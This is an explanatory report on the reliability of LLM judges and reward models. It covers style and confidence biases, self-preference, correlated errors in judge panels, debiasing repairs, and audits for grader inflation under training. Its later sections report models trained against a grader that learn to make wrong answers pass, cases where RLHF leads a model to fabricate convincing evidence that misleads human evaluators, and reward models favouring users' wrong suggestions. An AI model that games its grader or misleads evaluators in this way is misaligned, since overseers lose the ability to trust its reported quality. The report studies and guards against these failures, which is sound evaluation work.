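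A judge that doesn't know the facts can still respond to the wording. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and LLMs compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A reader can spot bad grammar without knowing the subject but may need to do some checking to find a factual error.

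This study compares different kinds of flaws, so it does not hold correctness fixed, and a very short answer may deserve a low mark for usefulness. Wu and Aji proposed rating qualities such as factual accuracy separately instead of asking for one overall preference. This significantly improved the LLM evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowd workers' evaluations. Asking a judge about correctness alone takes no extra effort, so it is worth doing, though the judge still needs the relevant facts.

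Code allows a stricter test, because a comment changes how a program reads without changing what it does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human-written solution to each problem. They removed all the comments and then added features that should not affect the verdict. The judges received the task and the code, with no tests or reference solution. GPT-4o's results on the Python programs convert to these acceptance rates:

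| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted (TPR) | Wrong programs accepted (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment crediting an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| Variables renamed with random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |

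The comment "correct code" raised the FPR by 12 points in Python and by 9 to 12 points in C++, Java and JavaScript. Overall accuracy changed little, falling in Python from 73.9% to 71.6%, because the judge also accepted more of the correct programs. This is another reason to report the two rates separately.

Crediting an expert had much less effect than directly claiming that the code was correct, which had a clear effect on both models. The expert label raised GPT-4o's FPR by 1 to 4 points, and 2 points is only about four programs out of 200. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the label sometimes raised the FPR and sometimes lowered it, so the evidence for an authority effect is weak here. Claims of correctness are realistic to test because assistants often make them about their own code.

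Moon and colleagues also told the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict, but the biases remained. Writing tests is much less informative than running them. Even with no comment, GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the wrong programs, so it would still be a poor judge if every style effect were removed. These models are old, and a current judge may do much better on beginners' problems.

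Style seems to matter much less when the judge is given the correct answer. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, gave GPT-4o-mini a reference answer and pairs of short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Some answers were plain statements and others began with a hedge such as "I think". When both answers were correct, the judge chose the plain one 1,276 times out of 1,280, although it could have declared a tie. When the hedged answer was correct and the plain one was wrong, it chose the wrong one only twice in 1,280 comparisons.

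The judge's preference for plain statements therefore almost never overrode correctness in this test. It could still distort a ranking, because if two models were equally accurate, the one that hedged more would rank lower.

The study also shows how easily badly worded test answers can make a judge seem biased against a style. In a pilot based on five questions, the judge accepted 95% of the correct plain answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik then found that some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous. After they rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 5,120 answers, the judge accepted more than 99% of both kinds. Someone fluent in the language should check that each rewritten answer keeps its original meaning before anyone attributes a gap like this to the judge.

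### Where judging without a reference works

Developers first adopted LLM judges largely because the judges predict well which answer people will prefer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites more than 80% agreement between strong judges and human preferences on general chat tasks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note earlier evidence that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. If a developer wants to know whether replies are friendly or easy to read, readers' opinions are close to the ground truth, and a reference answer would add little.

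Ratings given without a reference answer also carry some information about overall quality. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, strong judges' ratings correlated with those from humans or GPT-4 at nearly 0.6 on average. Ties were a bigger problem than scoring the rejected answer higher. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50% of pairs, the same score in about 42%, and a lower score in 7%.

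Many of those ties disappear if the evaluator averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. If the judge gives 7 and 8 equal probability, for example, the answer scores 7.5 instead of one or the other. Girrbach and colleagues found that this method, or asking whether an answer is good and using the probability of "yes" as its score, matched or improved average accuracy in choosing between answers, with gains of up to 5 points. Both methods require access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer. The labels in these tests are also mostly preferences, so a judge that agrees with them more often doesn't necessarily detect errors better.

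The case for judging correctness without a reference is strongest when the judge can do the task itself. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.78, which is good agreement, when choosing between answers to questions it had solved. If a current model can solve nearly every question in a pipeline, and its measured false positive rate is low, paying experts to write references may be a waste of money. High agreement with people's preferences doesn't show that a judge can do without references, because people also respond to fluency and often don't check the facts.

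### Judges grading their own output

Computing the error rates separately for each graded model also exposes self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. On average, Krumdick and colleagues' judges had a higher false positive rate on their own responses than on other models'. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own solution as one. Human references reduced the difference and also lowered both kinds of error overall.

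Some of a judge's leniency toward its own wrong answers probably has nothing to do with style, because a model that answers a question incorrectly is likely to make the same mistake when judging it. Recognition also seems to play a part. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work in which judges recognised and favoured their own writing, and later work that linked this preference to how familiar the text was to the judge. If familiarity is the cause, using a judge from another company may not remove the problem, because models from different companies can write in similar ways.

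Whatever the cause, a pipeline that compares a model with human experts should not use that model as the judge.

### Adding more judges

A panel of judges might do better than one unreliable judge. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

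A standard formula from survey statistics puts real panels between these extremes. Record each judge's error on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these errors have variance σ² for every judge, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. With *k* judges, the variance of the total number of errors is

*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average error:

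σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*.

For *m* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people was treated as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

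The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, and 9% of those answers were wrong.

Sentence pairs of this kind are often ambiguous, and Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two votes on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers closer to what judges normally evaluate.

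Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer judges on 400 RewardBench pairs. They found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. For one panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three judges were worth 1.41 independent votes. Each judge was still about 92% accurate, and their majority vote was about 93% accurate.

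Wrong labels could explain part of such a correlation. When a benchmark label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right counts as making the same error. If 3% of the labels were wrong, and the judges otherwise made independent mistakes on 5% of pairs, each judge would appear about 92% accurate and their errors would correlate at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among weaker judges, but those judges make many more real mistakes, so the result may not hold for frontier judges. The pairs that every frontier judge got "wrong" are worth rechecking by hand.

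Using judges of a different kind made a panel's errors more independent than using judges from a different company. The errors of frontier judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, and adding five such models to six frontier judges raised the panel's effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three-model frontier panel, because the small models were much less accurate. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel scored 71.3%, against 68.0% for the same three frontier models. Effective votes measure how independent the errors are and do not predict the majority's accuracy, so an evaluator has to test the whole panel on labelled answers.

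Judges that differ in design may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. When a decision model called Jev made its most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent.

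Panels are more useful against mistakes that only one judge makes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the safety policies that four judges had to apply, without changing their meaning, and recorded which verdicts changed. For every pair of judges, both changed their verdicts on fewer than 20% of the items where at least one did. A majority vote can cancel much of that instability. It protects far less against a false answer that all the judges find plausible, and a model trained to score well with the panel may learn to produce such answers.

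Even when a panel is worth using, an evaluator should not count each vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses using ten judges and repeated samples of 100 pairs. In one category, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

Money for extra judges may be better spent on labels. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, an AICET project at the National University of Singapore, used five labelled datasets to estimate and correct its judges' biases. This reduced the largest error in its results to 1.2%, about half the largest error of its best 14-model panel.

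## Testing a reward model for a preference for style

A reward model's errors come largely from the preference pairs it learned from, so rewording a prompt will not fix them. The pairs have no separate label for correctness. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, better formatted or more assertive, the model can learn to reward those features whether or not the answer is right.

### How training on pairs rewards style

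Reward models that score an answer with a single number are usually trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, which is based on a 1952 model of paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) still describe this loss as the dominant method for such models.

Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score for answer *y* to question *x*. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

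P(*y*⁺ preferred to *y*⁻) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If *y*⁺ is the answer people chose, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)).

Training reduces the average loss over all pairs of answers. The loss on a pair falls whenever the chosen answer's score increases relative to the rejected answer's, regardless of which feature of the answer caused the increase.

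Suppose a reward model cannot tell which of two answers is right but can tell which is longer, and people chose the longer one in 60% of the pairs. If *w* is the lead it gives to the longer answer, the average loss is

−0.6 log σ(*w*) − 0.4 log σ(−*w*).

The loss is lowest when σ(*w*) = 0.6, which makes *w* about 0.41. Training therefore gives length a positive reward, and the same calculation applies to lists, bold type or an assertive tone.

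The 60% in the example is realistic. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Although this imbalance was mild, reward models trained on such data showed a strong correlation between length and reward. The example shows one way this could happen. A lead of 0.41 corresponds to only a 60% chance that people prefer the longer answer, but anyone who uses the scores to pick a winner will pick the longer answer every time.

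The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same question, so adding 10 to every score for one question doesn't change it. A score of 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is probably right, and there is no natural pass mark for computing a false positive rate. Evaluators instead give the reward model pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one wrong, and count how often the correct one scores higher.

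Some newer reward models write out criteria and reasons before choosing an answer, but the reasons may have little to do with the choice. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained such a model by rewarding it only for picking the right winner. The accuracy of its final choices rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of its judgments on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They suggest that a model trained this way can pick the winner by length or style and then produce reasons to match. Rewarding the individual judgments as well, and adding guidance on choosing criteria, raised the accuracy of those judgments to 65.8%.

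### Nine comparisons for each question

In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer sentence with the same error scored 4.66.

Their benchmark, RM-Bench, tests for this on 1,327 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both correct and wrong, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the work of a stronger model. The researchers used unit tests and known solutions to determine which code and mathematics answers were correct. For chat, they had factual errors inserted into correct answers, and human annotators checked the results.

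Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine accuracies. Here is an invented example, in which each cell shows how often the correct answer scored higher:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
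|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer concise | 76% | 44% | 30% |
| Correct answer detailed | 93% | 74% | 52% |
| Correct answer detailed, with Markdown | 98% | 91% | 75% |

The three cells at the lower left are "easy" because the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and accuracy there averages 94%. The diagonal cells are "normal" because the styles match, and they average 75%. The cells at the upper right are "hard" because the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. They average 42%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

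The overall average is 70%, the same as for a model that ignored style and was right 70% of the time in every cell. An ordinary test set could make the style-driven model look better than the other. If the correct answer were more elaborate than the incorrect one in 60% of the pairs, the same in style in 30% and plainer in 10%, the style-driven model would score 83% and the other model would still score 70%.

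Suppose the gap between two rewards is the sum of a part due to content and a part due to style. When the styles match, the style part is roughly zero, so normal accuracy also shows how often the model can recognise the correct answer from its content. The style part increases the correct answer's lead in the easy cells and reduces it in the hard ones. Removing it would bring accuracy in all nine cells to about 75%, so the model would still choose the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

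### Scores in 2024 and since

In the original tests of nearly 40 reward models, the best average was 70.1%, and that model scored only 46.6% on the hard comparisons. On hard mathematics and code, it scored 28.4% and 30.7%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a much stronger series:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Skywork series, 8 billion parameters (best in 2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
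| V2, 0.6 billion parameters, built on Qwen3 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| V2, 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| V2, 8 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.1 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| V2, 8 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.1, with extra training pairs (experimental) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

Normal accuracy rose along with hard accuracy, so the best of these models both stopped rewarding style and became much better at telling the benchmark's correct answers from its wrong ones. The main models in the series were trained on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. In an experiment on one round of this selection, filtering the pairs with language models improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3.

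Results from 2026 vary widely. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% for a system based on Qwen3.5-27B, slightly below the 92.8% of the smaller Skywork model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 75.7%. General-purpose LLM judges have also improved. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B scored 80.9% on the hard comparisons, while the older, much larger Qwen3-235B scored 67.9%.

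A very high score on RM-Bench can be misleading, because a grader can learn the benchmark's own patterns. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 LLM judges to compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail, then used labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each attribute. Several judges reached near-perfect agreement with the labels on their RM-Bench pairs, which Cao and colleagues link to the clear style differences between the answers. For a reward model that may have trained on similar pairs, a nine-cell table built from the pipeline's own questions is better evidence.

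### Biases in newer reward models

A reward model can do well on RM-Bench and still have strong biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the Skywork model that averaged 92.8%. Their length test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one wrong solution to each. The wrong solutions averaged 183.9 words and the correct ones 171.1. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477.3 words.

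Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, first when the correct solution was concise and then when it was padded. An unbiased model would do equally well both times. The oldest of the five, based on DeBERTa, performed close to chance when the correct solutions were concise but usually chose them when they were padded. Someone who tested it only on long correct solutions would overestimate its ability to recognize correct mathematics.

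Several newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong solution above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. A padded correct solution may well deserve a lower score than a concise one, but it should still score higher than a wrong one.

The bias towards expressed confidence was more uniform. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers from four question sets. All five models favoured the direct version, even though a wrong answer ought to score higher with the hedge, because it is less misleading. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A hedge almost never changed the outcome for Datta and Baitalik's judge, but that judge had a reference answer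 to compare with.

The reward models also rewarded agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, with the high-scoring Skywork model doing so in 31%. RM-Bench would not reveal this, because its style comparisons vary only length and formatting.

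All five models were also sensitive to the order of answer options, and their scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

### What the repairs change

The simplest repair is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character. Length regression is more flexible. It uses many scored answers to estimate how reward tends to change with length, then subtracts that trend.

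Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared both with a method that works inside the reward model. They found the neurons whose activity tracked length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or word overlap with the question. They held those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. In one example, a long, neatly formatted answer said that a special "autumn hormone" turns leaves red. A reward model called FsfairX scored it slightly above a short correct answer, and the intervention reversed the order.

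Wang, Donoway and Murfet changed the training data instead. They estimated how each preference pair affected the model's losses on RM-Bench, gave more weight to pairs that would raise accuracy on hard comparisons while lowering it on easy ones, and retrained the model.

| Reward model and repair | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, no repair | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
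| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX, neuron intervention | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, no repair | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The neuron intervention had little effect on FsfairX, despite the autumn-leaves example, and raised hard accuracy by only 1.9 points on a second model. The other repairs mostly raised hard accuracy but lowered easy accuracy. After length regression, FsfairX did better when the correct answer was the plainer one, so the repair had replaced one style bias with another.

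Normal accuracy changed by less than two points in every case. These repairs altered how much style counted but left the models about as good as before at recognising a correct answer from its content. The same limit applies to the Schrödinger sentences. A perfect length correction would cancel the longer sentence's advantage and leave the correct answer ahead by about 0.01, which gives it a 50.2% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula.

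Fein and colleagues' own repair gives a more direct measurement. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over padded solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference as a "length direction". If *p* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is the activation for a new answer, the repaired model computes its score from

*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*.

They then had each reward model choose the best of 64 solutions to GSM8K problems not used to find the direction. The repair reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward within each problem from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen solutions that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain in accuracy would probably be larger for a model that started with a stronger length bias.

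The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging, but it failed for agreement with the user because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) handles several biases together by editing only the reward model's last step, which turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. The method first learns how to weaken the influence of attributes such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. For each new dataset, it then selects the edits that seem most relevant, using the answers and their scores but no labels. Average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 52.5% to 60.8% across five reward models, compared with 56.8% for a baseline that retrained the models.

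That is a useful gain from an edit that takes little effort, but hard accuracy alone can't show whether the model became neutral about style or started to penalise it. The length regression result would also look excellent on hard accuracy. BiasReducer limits the risk by capping how much each edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference data. An evaluator considering BiasReducer should still compute easy and normal accuracy on the pipeline's own questions.

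### When another bias takes over

A repair to a reward model can appear to work on a fixed set of answers but fail once a model trains on the repaired scores. Length, confidence and agreement with the user tend to occur together, so a model that can no longer gain reward from one may gain it from another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a length penalty.

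Researchers trained a small Llama model to maximise the Skywork reward model's score, minus a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But the Llama model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes.

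Hedges add words, and reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores, so a length penalty further trains a model to drop them. This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, some of which may come from giving shorter answers. The experiment also covers only one small model and one reward model.

Agreement with the user did not change significantly in this experiment, but a length penalty could plausibly encourage it elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average.

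Fixed benchmarks can miss such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can, in general, distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or lowers real quality. This holds even if the score accounts for each answer's true quality. In their proof, they vary only the model that will train on the rewards and keep the reward model, the repair and the test answers the same. Every benchmark score stays the same, but the repair succeeds with one starting model and fails with another.

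They also found a practical case when they re-tested length regression on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of chat prompts, the regression cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and selection compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the regression.

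Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and related studies and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend testing a repaired reward model with at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness. Testing doesn't require a full training run. An evaluator can generate, say, 16 answers to each of a few hundred questions with known answers, and have the original and repaired reward models each choose the best answer to each question. If the repaired model's choices are shorter but not correct more often, the repair has changed only the style of the output.

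## Checking a model that is trained against its grader

The tests described so far measure a grader on a fixed set of answers. Once a developer trains a model on the grader's scores, or keeps the highest-scoring of many answers, the answers shift towards whatever the grader accepts. The false positive rate can then rise substantially even though the grader has not changed.

### How a small error rate grows

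In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N answers from a model and keeps one that the judge accepts. Suppose the model cannot solve a question, and the judge accepts 5% of its wrong answers. With 16 independent samples, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. With 64 samples, it is 96%.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on code. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them by reading them, without access to the unit tests. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed the tests. When the judge chose from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

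Training does a similar search by changing the model. Suppose 10% of a model's wrong answers contain a kind of mistake that the judge misses 90% of the time, and the judge misses the mistakes in the rest 10% of the time. The FPR is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A wrong answer with the first kind of mistake is nine times as likely to be rewarded in training as any other wrong answer. If that kind comes to make up 90% of the wrong answers, the FPR will rise to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, even though the judge would still give every answer the same verdict as before.

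The same thing can happen without any change to the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a model's prompt to raise its scores from a judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser produced a prompt that wrapped every explanation in boilerplate containing them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

### Running the audit

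An evaluator can detect this by keeping a second check that neither the model nor the grader ever sees. These steps follow Zhou's audit, with a few additions:

1. Set aside questions whose answers a program can check exactly, such as arithmetic problems or code with tests. Keep the questions out of training and the correct answers out of every prompt.
2. Before training, have the model answer these questions. Record the grader's pass rate, the accuracy according to the exact check, the TPR and the FPR.
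3. Repeat this with fresh answers at regular points during training, or for each value of N in best-of-N selection. If training also updates the grader, score the answers with a frozen copy of the original grader as well.
4. Plot the pass rate and accuracy together. If the pass rate rises and accuracy doesn't, stop training and read some of the wrong answers that the grader accepted.
5. Train a second copy of the model in the same way, but with the exact check as its reward. Run both versions with several random seeds.

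The FPR needs its own line on the plot because rising accuracy can hide an increase in it. Suppose accuracy goes from 50% to 80% while the FPR goes from 0.2 to 0.5, and the grader accepts every correct answer. The judge–truth gap stays at 10 points, but the grader now accepts half of the wrong answers instead of a fifth.

Developers should also avoid using the hidden questions to choose between many versions of a model, because the chosen version's accuracy will then look slightly too good. Using a separate set of questions for the final measurement prevents this.

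The pass-rate formula also gives an upper limit on the gap. Write FNR for the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, so that FNR = 1 − TPR. Then

gap = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy

= (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR.

The FPR cannot exceed 1 and the second term cannot be less than 0, so

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy.

This bound is true by arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It is still useful because it shows how far a pass rate could overstate a model's accuracy. The limit is 5 points for a model that is right 95% of the time and 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. How close training brings the overstatement to this limit has to be measured.

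### A higher pass rate with no gain in accuracy

Zhou's main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and problems from GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them itself without a reference answer. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used direct preference optimisation to train the model to make the accepted ones more likely. To keep accuracy low, Zhou turned off the model's reasoning mode and asked for only a short trace and a final answer.

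After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy grew from about 51 points to 73.5, close to the maximum of about 80 it would reach if the judge passed every answer.

Before training, the judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers, so anyone who had tested it on labelled answers would probably have rejected it. An 8-billion-parameter model judging its own answers on a smaller set of questions was stricter at first, accepting 44% of the wrong ones, but after training it accepted 93%.

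The wrong answers that the grader accepted were shorter on average after training, so a length penalty on the reward would not have helped. These answers were neatly structured but contained arithmetic errors.

To test whether the judge's reward caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with exact match as the reward. The gap changed by less than 1 point and accuracy rose by 3 points, whereas training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. This is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the inflation, but much weaker evidence that it stopped the model from learning mathematics, because the model learned very little in this setup even when it was rewarded for matching the true answers.

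### Giving the wrong answers to other judges

A developer might expect a larger judge, or one from another company, to catch errors that the model learned to get past its own judge. Zhou had several other models judge the 4-billion-parameter model's answers from before and after training. These results are from one of the three runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | TPR − FPR before | TPR − FPR after |
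|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

After training, every judge accepted more wrong answers, including the judges that were not used in training. Llama seems to have done best, but the share of right answers it accepted (its TPR) also fell, from 75% to 65%, so it became almost as bad as the others at telling right answers from wrong ones.

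The panel in the last row passed an answer only if models from three families all accepted it. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run, and 65% on average over the three runs. Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding two more judges made almost no difference, as expected from panels worth few effective votes.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56% of wrong answers before the training and 85% after it.

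Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible. Training makes wrong answers more plausible, so every judge accepts more of them, and a stricter voting rule can't reject the ones that convince all the judges. Making the judge work out its own answer first was far more effective, because it could then compare the trained model's answer with its own.

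### When people are the graders

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing to people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward model's scores. They had a Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choose one of two answers to a question and argue for its choice. Human evaluators, who could consult the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

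With a reward model built for this task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% before training to 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than chance. With a reward model based on general chat preferences, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. The model's own accuracy barely changed in either case. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward.

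Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in programming, where they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests, but their false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after this training.

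Three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage carefully, so people with more time would probably make fewer errors. But the time limit was the same before and after training, so it does not explain the increase in errors. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

### How far Zhou's result extends

The gap was much smaller in the settings where Zhou's model was usually right:

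| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B model, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| GSM8K, 8B model, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| GSM-Plus (variations on GSM8K), 4B model, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions), 4B model | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

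A judge can be poor even when the gap is small. On GSM-Plus, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers.

Zhou suggests estimating the risk before training by multiplying the false positive rate by the share of wrong answers. The resulting score separates the high-accuracy settings from the low-accuracy ones but does not rank the four sizes of Qwen3 correctly. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score of the four, at 0.30, but ended with the second-largest gap, so a low score before training does not justify skipping the audit.

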